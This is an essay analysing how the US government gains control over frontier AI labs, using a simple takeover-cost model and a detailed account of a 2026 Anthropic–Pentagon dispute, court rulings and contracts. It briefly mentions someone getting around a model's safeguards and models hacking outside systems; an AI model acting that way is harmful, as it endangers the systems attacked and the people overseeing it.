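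Threat stories may also affect officials differently from the public. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that people resist such stories about technology they use every day, because the stories compete with their own experience, but put up little resistance to stories about an abstract future AGI. That may explain why the public can use chatbots constantly and still fear superintelligence. It explains the Trump administration less well. According to Transformer, Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, dismissed the prospect of AGI arriving soon as a harmful distraction that events had all but disproved. Yet the same administration restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, after officials came to believe that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. A weakness in one model seems to have moved them more than a general story about AGI.

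Many of the government's measures were not exceptional. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that rules requiring companies to report on training and test results are standard in fields like aviation and pharmaceuticals. They think a system in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every model above a certain capability would probably require securitization first. Contracts and voluntary testing, which make up most of what the labs have done for the state, don't require securitization.

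Even where a threat claim succeeds, the theory doesn't predict what kind of control will follow. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China, finds that similar language about threats has led to different practices, and attributes this to institutional differences. So lab leaders' warnings may have made state control easier to defend, but they alone can't explain why it came through military contracts and improvised restrictions.

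### Dependence on a supplier

A military can come to depend on a lab without anyone announcing it. An office starts using a model because it is convenient. It rebuilds its procedures around the model, connects it to classified data and stops training people to do the work in other ways. Eventually, a refusal or an outage at the lab would interrupt military operations. Officials then want a guarantee that the model will stay available and that the lab can't forbid particular uses. If the lab won't give one, they look for ways to compel it. Writing in the Cairo Review, Triolo expects officials to consider purchasing pressure, export controls, security classification and orders under the Defense Production Act.

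The political scientist Henry Farrell explains why this can happen even under a government that favors private business. In Programmable Mutter's *Who loses from the Anthropic fight?*, he argues that governments have contracted out so many tasks that they struggle to perform basic functions without private companies. A president who wants firm control over the executive branch then has to rely on companies that have their own goals. Farrell thinks this probably explains much of the Trump administration's discomfort with Anthropic.

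His main example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that Elon Musk's SpaceX provided to Ukraine during the war. The Pentagon's dependence on Starlink gave Musk power over it, and so gave the Pentagon a reason to reduce that power. The Pentagon official Colin Kahl wanted a contract so that Musk couldn't switch the service off at will. On the phone, Kahl thanked Musk, acknowledged what the service had cost and asked for a few weeks to work something out.

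But Kahl was looking for a contract, and many states that fear losing a supplier will start with one. They may also switch suppliers, as the Pentagon did with most of its AI work after its talks with Anthropic failed. A military can depend heavily on the industry without depending on any single company, and it can threaten to switch to get better terms from each one. The mechanism explains growing state control over how AI is used quite well, but it would explain a takeover only if one lab became very hard to replace.

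### Capacity to intervene

To control a lab, a government needs people who can judge what a model can do, secure computers to run it on, tests whose results officials trust, and lab staff with security clearances. Building all this from nothing would take years. Cooperation builds it in advance, usually for good reasons unrelated to a takeover. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organization RAND that, without government help, labs may be unable to stop determined foreign states from stealing model weights. A lab that takes this seriously may have to give the government access.

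The June 2026 executive order shows how voluntary access can help the state exert control. It set up classified benchmarking for models that labs choose to show the government before release, though it rejected a licensing system. Triolo sees the order partly as preparation for government intervention in a crisis. Officials who already have a model, a set of tests and a contact at the lab can object to a release within days because they don't first have to find out what the model does.

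This makes some kinds of control much easier than others. Testers learn how a finished model behaves, which is useful for deciding whether to release it or how the military may use it. They learn little about how to train the next model, and jhallard's account of a seizure suggested that this unwritten knowledge is the hardest part of a lab to capture. Engineers who work inside an intelligence agency may pass on more of it, but the agency would still be far from able to run a frontier lab.

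Testing offices may also prevent drastic action. Triolo lists loss of visibility among the developments that could push Washington toward harder control. Officials might discover a major training run or a jump in capability too late, or be unable to evaluate it themselves. Regular early access makes such a surprise less likely. Triolo also warns that labs might keep too much independence until a crisis forces a rushed intervention with a weak legal basis. A testing office can therefore reduce the chance of a seizure, even though it makes delayed releases more likely.

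### When voluntary steps become the minimum

A voluntary concession can be hard to take back. One lab offers officials something it can easily provide, such as an early look at a model. Officials build a routine around it, and other labs match the offer to avoid seeming uncooperative. A lab that then refuses has to explain itself, and an official who wants a binding rule can say that it would only require what everyone already does.

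Early access seems to be going this way, since several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect it. Military use followed a similar path. After OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses, Meta offered its Llama models to the US government for national security work, as the AI Now Institute notes, and Google dropped its weapons pledge shortly afterward. When the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" in early 2026, a lab that kept its own limits stood out far more than it would have two years earlier. The sequence fits the mechanism but doesn't prove it, because growing military demand could have caused both the labs' policy changes and the Pentagon's insistence.

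Government actions set precedents as well. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalization usually begins with equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government purchasing rather than outright seizure. Farrell warns companies on good terms with the current president that if one administration uses the Defense Production Act to force a lab to supply what it wants, the next could use it against SpaceX or Palantir. Having cooperated with the previous administration would give those companies little protection.

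Precedents can also lapse. Triolo says the 2023 reporting order established the principle that frontier models deserve special government attention, but the order did not survive the change of president. In late May 2026 the White House withdrew a draft order on frontier models, then issued a slightly modified version. The Commerce Department took down a page announcing new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI soon after publishing it. Voluntary practices seem to become more binding when officials have an immediate use for them, and may weaken when a new government has other priorities.

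### Would officials have got there anyway?

One objection is that officials didn't need the labs to tell them AI was a security matter. In November 2020, two years before ChatGPT, the Congressional Research Service published a report on AI and national security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that military themes made up 43.7 percent of the passages they coded in it. The 2019 commission report mentioned China 696 times. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that officials would react to what they saw happening. He expected the mood in Washington to darken around 2026 or 2027 and the national security state to get heavily involved "in one form or another".

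Critics can reply that industry helped write some of this early material. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the national security commission, whose members Transformer describes as mostly industry insiders. Officials also depend on the labs to learn what new models can do, so the labs influence what alarms officials and when.

That reply is more convincing about when officials came to see AI as a security matter than about whether they would have. Military interest in a technology that can find software vulnerabilities or help choose targets would have come sooner or later. But the objection weakens only the argument from framing. Even if officials would have reached the security view unaided, labs still make them more dependent by selling to them and more capable by training their testers.

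### If the warnings are true

Even if warnings bring state control closer, it doesn't follow that labs should stop giving them. A lab that believes its model could help someone attack a power grid has a duty to say so. Silence would also be risky for the lab, since officials who discovered the danger themselves would have good reason to stop trusting it. And if the danger is real, more state control might be the right result.

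But labs can choose how to give a true warning. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish between describing a risk, which calls for precautions and steady management, and describing an enemy, which justifies emergency powers. A lab could report that its model makes it easier to design a pathogen and ask for safeguards, without adding that America must stay ahead of China. They also note that countries worried about their own safety can protect everyone. A state that requires safeguards against biological misuse makes other countries safer too. Warnings about rivals are therefore the most likely to invite unusual state power, and they rest on weaker evidence than warnings that models can be misused.

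A lab's careful wording may not help for long. An official who hears only that a model can find vulnerabilities at scale will soon ask whether China has such a model. The summary of a Bennett School of Public Policy essay collection (2026) suggests that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. Once both governments act on it, a lab that declines to repeat it will probably change very little.

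### The defense-contractor outcome

The hardest objection for critics of cooperation to answer is that a company can work closely with the military for decades and remain privately owned. Lockheed Martin builds fighter jets for the Pentagon, employs many people with security clearances and needs government permission to sell its weapons abroad, yet it still belongs to private shareholders. Triolo thinks frontier labs are more likely to end up like Lockheed than to be nationalized. He expects private ownership with mandatory reporting, security clearances and government priority in a crisis, because that fits the American system better than a takeover.

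Critics can accept all of this, since they are mainly worried about control. The Loop's *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power* makes a related point about export controls on advanced chips, which let the state influence AI development without owning the companies involved. The comparison with defense contractors may also make the outcome sound milder than it would be. Few civilians want a fighter jet, so government control over who may buy one hardly affects them. But a lab sells much the same model to soldiers, hospitals and students, so a government with rights over the lab like those it has over defense contractors could decide what all of them may use.

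The objection is mostly right about ownership, though. If dependence, testing and precedent give the state what it wants from a private lab, they also remove much of its reason to buy the lab. But in a crisis, cooperation could make a takeover more likely, because a government would find it easier if it already had its own testers, security-cleared contacts inside the lab and a public used to seeing AI as a weapon.

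## A simple model of the state's choice, and whether the labs' conduct matters

People who think cooperation protects the labs and people who think it endangers them both imagine a government weighing what it would gain from a takeover against what it would lose. A single inequality can express both views. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the quantities in it and the numbers below are hypothetical.

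### When a takeover pays

Let B be the value to the state of full use of a lab's models. Under contract, the state gets a share s of that value. As owner it could use the models however it liked, but staff would leave and work would slow down, destroying a share d. It would also pay K, the legal and political cost of the takeover, including compensation. A contract is then worth sB to the state and a takeover is worth (1 − d)B − K, so a takeover pays when

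B(1 − d − s) > K

| Case | B | d | s | K | B(1 − d − s) | Does a takeover pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some cooperation | 100 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 30 | 20 | No |
| Refusal | 100 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 30 | 50 | Yes |
| Close cooperation that raises only s | 100 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 30 | 5 | No |
| Close cooperation that also changes B, d and K | 200 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 15 | 50 | Yes |

The refusal row and the row below it support cooperation, while the last row counts against it. In that last row, the military has come to depend on the lab, which raises B, and cleared staff, testing offices, weapons talk and precedents have lowered d and K. The lab gives the state the same share as in the row above, but the state now gains by taking over.

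Most of that reversal comes from the fall in d. If d stays at 0.3 while B doubles and K halves, the left side is only 10, below a cost of 15. With d at 0.1, either of the other two changes is enough by itself to produce the reversal. So in this example the critics' argument depends on cooperation making a takeover less destructive. They have little evidence that it does, since government testers learn little about how to train the next model.

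Rearranging the inequality gives the share a lab must supply to be safe, 1 − d − K/B, which is 0.4 with the numbers in the first row. As B grows, K/B shrinks and the safe share rises toward 0.7 but never passes it. Once s reaches 1 − d, the left side of the inequality is zero and no rise in B can make a takeover worthwhile, because the state already gets as much from the intact lab as it would from the damaged one.

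K probably grows as well. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, OpenAI was reportedly seeking money in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion. If compensation rose in step with B, the state would be no more tempted to take over a more capable lab than a weaker one. But share prices depend on what a lab can earn, and a model's military value could rise much faster than those earnings.

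### Can a contract deliver nearly everything?

So a lot depends on how close s can come to 1. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a company. If a contract could cover every situation, they argue, the choice would make no difference, because the government could give an employee and a contractor the same instructions. Real contracts are incomplete, so it matters who holds the residual control rights, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. For example, a company running an immigration detention center in New Jersey was able to stay within its contract while hiring guards whose experience was in guarding warehouse goods.

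In their model, a manager can put effort into cutting costs, which also lowers quality, or into improving quality. A private owner keeps all the savings from a cut and ignores the damage, but must bargain with the government over payment for an improvement and gets half the gain. A public employee needs permission for either and gets λ/2 of the net gain, where λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of an idea's benefit that the government could not realize without that employee. Private provision is better when improvements matter a lot and cost-cutting does little harm. If cost-cutting does serious damage, and either there is little to improve or the staff are hard to replace, public provision is better.

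On this basis Hart and colleagues favor private weapons makers, since a government can specify how a weapon must perform and innovation is enormously important. But they favor keeping foreign policy and the armed forces inside government. Nobody can write down in advance what American policy should be if Russia changes its government, so a private State Department could demand a new payment whenever policy had to change, which economists call hold-up. A company that owned nuclear weapons could threaten to withhold them in an emergency. A general might try the same thing, but the government can fire a general on suspicion, while it has to wait for a contractor to clearly breach the contract, which may be too late.

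Some uses of a frontier model suit a private contractor, and others suit state control. An agency that buys a model to find software vulnerabilities can test it and benefits from a private lab's drive to improve. A model that helps commanders through crises nobody predicted is more like the armed forces, which the state runs itself. The more the military uses AI for judgment instead of well-defined tasks, the weaker the case for leaving it to a contractor.

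An "any lawful use" clause is a neat answer to this problem because it gives the state the right to decide, within the law, about every use the contract doesn't list. That transfers a large amount of residual control without transferring any shares. Hart, in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, writes that such rights are "like any other good" and that it is sometimes efficient to split them between several owners. But the clause applies to the model the lab delivers, and the lab still chooses what to train next and how it will behave. In the hypothetical dispute by jhallard, the military wins access to a new model and then finds that it declines to sort intercepted messages. A contract might therefore bring s close to 1 for this year's known tasks but leave next year's model largely uncovered.

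Officials also have to guess whether s will last. Suppose B is 200, d is 0.3 and K is 30. A lab certain to supply 0.65 is safe from takeover, because the left side is 10, which is below K. If officials see a 30 percent chance that the lab will change its mind and supply only 0.2, the share they expect falls to 0.515 and the left side rises to 37, which makes a takeover worthwhile. This example roughly illustrates Ben Thompson's worry about a private veto.

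In the model, a willing rival also protects a lab. Hart and colleagues assume one supplier and one buyer who are at least partly locked into dealing with each other, and they note that competition usually strengthens the case for private supply. If a rival's model can do 80 percent of what the state wants, only 20 of the original 100 is at stake in any one lab. Even a lab that refuses everything is then safe, since 20 × 0.7 is 14, well under a cost of 30.

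Their model is less helpful for estimating d. Key researchers are very hard to replace, so λ is close to 1, and the model predicts that they would work almost as hard on quality for the state as for a private owner. But the model leaves out other employers, and an unhappy AI researcher can take an idea to a rival lab. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* also drops the assumption that public managers lack drive because they are easier to replace. It attributes their weak incentives to their lack of control rights and to a government's greater readiness to cover losses. Both would apply at a state-owned lab even if its staff were irreplaceable.

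### Why a lab is not like a mine

Even a good contract may get worse over time. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described an "obsolescing bargain" between multinational companies and their host countries. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains how it works. Before a mining company invests, it can go elsewhere, so the government offers generous terms. Once the mine exists, the company can't move it, and local firms gradually learn to do the same work. The government then raises taxes, adds conditions and may eventually expropriate the mine, particularly if profits are far higher than expected.

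The theory explains the seizures of mines and oil fields in the early 1970s quite well, but it explains manufacturing much less well. Eden and colleagues report that high-technology companies mostly kept their bargaining power by continually bringing in new technology that the host country couldn't easily copy. Foreign carmakers in Mexico even gained bargaining power after they arrived, as local suppliers came to depend on them and the government waited for further technology.

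Frontier labs look more like those carmakers than like a copper mine. Copper in the ground keeps about the same value after a seizure, but a seized model becomes outdated within months, and most of a lab's value lies in models it has not yet built. As long as people at the lab keep producing know-how that the state can't produce itself, d stays high and the bargain should not decay.

But the comparison is only partly reassuring for the labs, which also own land, power equipment and huge stocks of chips. jhallard thinks they resemble heavy industry more than most people realize. A government could hand an existing data center to a friendlier lab within weeks, if that lab were able to run it. Vernon's companies were also foreign and could go elsewhere. When Canada tried to tighten its hold on oil, the multinationals moved rigs out of the country and enlisted Washington's support. An American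 lab in a dispute with Washington has no other home government to turn to, but it can gather allies at home, which raises K. In 1971 Chile nationalized two American copper companies. Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside the country, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got none.

Automating research could make a lab more like a mine, because a state can seize the software that does the work. If the government waits for that, which jhallard calls "nationalization by patience", technical progress lowers d whether or not a lab cooperates. d may not fall all the way, because the judgment of the last 50 people in the building might never be automated.

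### The view that capability decides

If capability raises B and lowers d whatever the labs do, their conduct may hardly matter. The growing government involvement that Barnett and Scher expect fits this view, and so do two of the four triggers for harder control that Triolo lists in the Cairo Review: a model that crosses a dangerous threshold, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough, which a lab's goodwill would not prevent. The inequality gives this result if the changes in B and d are large enough. With B at 1,000, d at 0.3 and K at 30, even the closely cooperating lab in the table becomes worth taking over, because 1,000 × 0.05 is 50, which is more than K.

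Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, gives the most detailed version. It forecasts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. Two years of rapid progress would produce the first frightening demonstrations, perhaps a model that hacks critical systems on its own or helps novices make biological weapons. Scientists, executives and officials would agree that AI much smarter than people was close. The government would then conclude that startups could not protect such a system from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command it. Aschenbrenner points out that private companies make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished weapon.

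He did not expect literal nationalization, though he said it might happen. He thought the relationship could resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture of cloud companies, labs and government. The labs would agree to merge, more or less voluntarily. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Much of this is an extreme form of soft nationalization, so he could be right without any lab changing owners.

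By December 2026 the alarming demonstrations had occurred. Anthropic's Mythos was one, and OpenAI's models had hacked outside systems, as Basu notes. Security officials had also become more central to policy. The director of national intelligence chairs the federal AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

But the response left the labs as rivals that raise their own money from investors, rather than merging them into a national project. On September 29 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page White House accord that Basu describes as formalizing self-regulation. In December they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

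That doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, whose prediction runs until 2028 and who expected a slow and clumsy start. The atomic bomb project began that way. Washington set up a uranium committee in 1939 and gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000, but didn't begin a full effort to build a bomb until December 1941. But the record so far counts against the stronger claim that frightening capabilities lead quickly to a government project, especially since there was already an official push for one. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first.

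Others agreed with Aschenbrenner that AI would become enormously powerful but rejected his conclusion. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts that spending will grow enough to produce AGI and that armies will find it essential, but argues that a state takeover of research need not follow. *Soft Nationalization*, the 2024 essay that introduced the term, argued that an industry with more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants was unlike nuclear research, and predicted that the state would impose controls one at a time. So far, events in 2026 have fit that prediction better than Aschenbrenner's. Both give the labs' conduct a minor role, since in both the state responds mainly to outside events.

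Capability might determine whether the state gets more control, and the labs' conduct might determine what form that control takes. As B grows, officials have a reason to want more from every lab, but they can get it through a contract, an order or a takeover, and a lab's behavior may well affect which they choose.

### Motives and options outside the inequality

B includes only what the state gains by using the models, but people also propose public ownership for other reasons. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which opposes the idea, lists safety, security, jobs and sharing the wealth among the usual arguments for it. A military contract helps only with security. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes public ownership if the labs fail financially, when they would be cheap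 to buy and K would therefore be low. Cooperating with the Pentagon would not address that argument.

Cooperation might even strengthen some of these other motives. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) urges the American left to expropriate an industry he calls deeply dangerous and describes as "embedding itself within the Security State". Such critics could see cooperation that reassures defense officials as another reason for public ownership.

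A government may also want to keep a model away from everyone else. Let N be the value of doing so, and suppose only a takeover achieves it. The condition becomes B(1 − d − s) + N > K. A lab that serves the state well enough that s = 1 − d is no longer safe from a takeover, because N alone can exceed K. A high d doesn't deter the state either, since a lab that collapses after a seizure stops supplying the state's enemies. But if an export order would also keep the model away from others, the state can get N without a takeover.

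The largest omission is that the inequality includes only two choices for the state, a contract or a takeover. In the refusal row, the contract is worth 20 to the state and a takeover is worth 70 − 30, or 40. An order forcing the lab to supply a share of 0.6, at a political and legal cost of 10, would be worth 50, so the state should choose the order. Refusal would then lead to much more state control without nationalization. Someone who watched only for a change of ownership would wrongly conclude that refusing had no consequences for the lab.

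### What the evidence has to settle

With hypothetical numbers the inequality can support either side, so the argument turns on what governments and labs actually do. These questions separate the views most clearly:

1. When a lab refuses the state's terms, do officials move toward owning it, or do they switch suppliers and punish it in other ways? The claim that cooperation prevents nationalization needs refusal to make ownership more likely. If refusal brings only penalties and orders, cooperation protects a lab from those and not from a takeover.
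2. Do agreements survive surprises? If officials reopen deals with labs that have already accepted their terms, s can't be close to 1, and a lab can't buy lasting safety by signing.
3. Does cooperation give the state tools that it later turns on the labs that cooperated? The critics need cases in which testing offices, cleared staff or earlier concessions made a later intervention easier, and ideally cases in which they made it less damaging to the lab's work.
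4. Do labs with similar models get similar treatment from the same government, however they behave? If they do, capability explains more than conduct. Large differences between a cooperative lab and a defiant one would count against the view that conduct hardly matters.
5. When officials or politicians call for a public stake, what reasons do they give? Complaints about military access would suggest that serving the military helps. If they talk about jobs, public revenue or keeping models from foreigners, a lab could meet every request from the Pentagon and still find itself facing a government that wants to own it.

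## The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute as a test of contracting

In early 2026 several labs with comparable models faced the same demand from the same officials, and one of them, Anthropic, refused. Its dispute with the Pentagon is therefore the nearest thing to an experiment on whether cooperation protects a lab. The dispute is also unusually well documented, because Anthropic sued in two courts and the government had to produce emails and memoranda that would otherwise have stayed private. The courts disagreed about why the government had acted, and a lab deciding how to behave would draw different lessons from each court's account.

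### A trusted supplier with two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next, and Judge Rita Lin based it mostly on facts that neither side disputed. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. The $200 million award followed in July, and in August Anthropic agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

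By January 2026 Anthropic had made its policy for Pentagon work looser than its commercial one, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Throughout, it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks targets without a person deciding. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it. Before March 2026 the department had identified no supply-chain risk from the company.

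### The demand and the deadline

The dispute began in fall 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Starting December 4, Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomy, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered more than once to help the department switch suppliers.

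On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In his AI strategy memorandum, he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. After that, letting Anthropic keep its limits would have required an exception to his own rule.

A military operation had meanwhile made officials more suspicious of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record linked the question to Palantir and to the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael later wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that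 the company had no objection to that use.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the second implies that the department needs a company that the first would label too dangerous to use.

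### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The next day, in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein distinguished the second threat from the Biden administration's use of the same law. The 2023 reporting order relied on Title VII, which lets the government gather information. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which lets the government compel companies to act.

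Title I of the Defense Production Act gives the government two powers. The first lets it put its orders ahead of other customers' orders. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software, but it would only have given the Pentagon faster access to the same version of Claude that other customers get. The second lets the president make companies accept contracts, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. This power is worded very broadly but remains largely untested.

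The reach of this second power depends on whether the government wants an existing product or a new one. Suppose the Pentagon demanded Claude without the contractual limits but did not ask for changes to the model. Officials could argue that the product was the same and only the terms of sale had changed. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of its service and that it does not sell Claude to anyone without them. A regulation under the act helps the company somewhat, because by default a firm may reject an order for an item it does not supply. But the Commerce Department can direct otherwise, and Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government.

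An order to retrain Claude without its built-in refusals would be much harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the DPA does not clearly say that companies must make things they do not already make. Courts have recently been skeptical when agencies claim vast powers from ambiguous laws. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one magistrate judge refused to order. The government would have a stronger legal basis than the FBI had, because the FBI relied on a general procedural statute, while the DPA explicitly grants powers to compel companies. Anthropic could also argue, though the courts have not settled the question, that training a model is a form of expression and that forcing it to remove the refusals would compel it to express values it rejects.

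Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, was among the commentators who called this kind of compulsion soft nationalization. The term fits because Anthropic could not have declined the sale or decided what the buyer did with the product, though its shareholders would have kept their shares. An order to supply Claude without limits would have transferred roughly the same rights as a signed "any lawful use" clause, but without the company's consent. A retraining order would have gone further by interfering in how the lab makes its models.

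Hegseth never issued either order, and may not have needed to. Rozenshtein notes that a threat only has to be credible enough to change behavior, so Hegseth may have been relying on the legal uncertainty. A company that received such an order would probably have complied under protest, since refusing can be a crime, and within days asked a court to block it. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but he concedes a good deal to the government in his analysis.

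### The ban and the designation

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time.

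Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation a little over an hour later. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would bar a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began removing Claude within days.

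Hegseth signed the formal determination afterward, on March 3, relying on a four-page memorandum that Michael had finished the day before. On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That same day, Anthropic received the letter designating it a risk. In April the company briefed senior officials on Mythos and later gave government partners access to it. According to news reports, the National Security Agency was deploying Mythos around the time Amodei was discussing it with the White House.

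More than a hundred business clients contacted Anthropic with concerns about the penalties, and the company estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. On March 26, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court. Most of Anthropic's revenue growth that year came after her ruling had removed much of the pressure, so that growth is weak evidence that a lab could survive such a campaign without a court's help.

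### What the other labs accepted

OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes and kept its own safety stack. In early March, after public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording that barred intentional surveillance of Americans. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo described in Lin's order, though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken Anthropic's place.

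According to Rozenshtein, Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work before the February 24 meeting, and other leading companies had accepted them for unclassified work. Those companies presumably included Google, which held one of the four 2025 awards.

| Lab | What it conceded | What the state then did to it in this dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dropped most limits on military use, but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Banned it across the government, designated it a supply-chain risk and told contractors to stop dealing with it |
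| OpenAI | Accepted all lawful uses, with its own safety stack and later a bar on intentional surveillance of Americans | Gave it military work that Anthropic was losing |
| xAI | Reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, including for classified work | No penalty |
| Google | Dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 and presumably accepted the terms for unclassified work | No penalty |

Anthropic and OpenAI made more similar concessions than the difference in their treatment suggests. Anthropic had agreed to most of what the Pentagon asked for, and OpenAI ended up with some contractual protection against one of the two uses that Anthropic would not allow. But OpenAI had accepted that the law sets the outer limit on use, while Anthropic wanted its prohibitions to hold even where the law would permit the use. Officials complained that this amounted to a private veto.

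### Two courts and two explanations

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the designation rested on two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Challenges under FASCSA go directly to the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit.

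The appeals court declined to suspend the FASCSA designation on April 8. According to the docket history in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. So for most of the year the FASCSA designation remained in force while the other designation was blocked.

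On August 27 the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them in public. The two limits had been in place for two years while the department praised Claude and raised Anthropic's clearance, so the limits alone could not explain the sudden loss of trust. In his memorandum, Michael attributed the increased risk largely to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". His email the day after the designation also suggested that he did not really think Anthropic was a saboteur.

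The government also failed to support its technical case. Its lawyers offered no evidence that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a battle, as Michael had warned it might, and they conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin ruled that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond and that the company did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. But she stressed that the department was free to buy AI from any company.

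The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals reached the opposite result, by two votes to one, on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. Katsas also gave more weight to incidents that Lin had played down. Claude's restrictions had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once, and the questions about the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Lin had noted that the best-known refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, involved the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had helped resolve them.

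The majority read "manipulate" broadly enough to cover acts without bad intent. As quoted by Bot Mutiny, the judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions were "noble" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They answered the argument that Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model by pointing out that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the military cannot rely forever on systems "trapped in amber". This is a practical example of the weakness of incomplete contracts.

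Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage and did not apply to a contractor that openly enforced limits in its contract. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, shares her concern. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling could let the government use a protection against foreign espionage to coerce suppliers. The association had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, but the majority's reading does seem broad enough to cover any lab that trains its models to refuse some requests.

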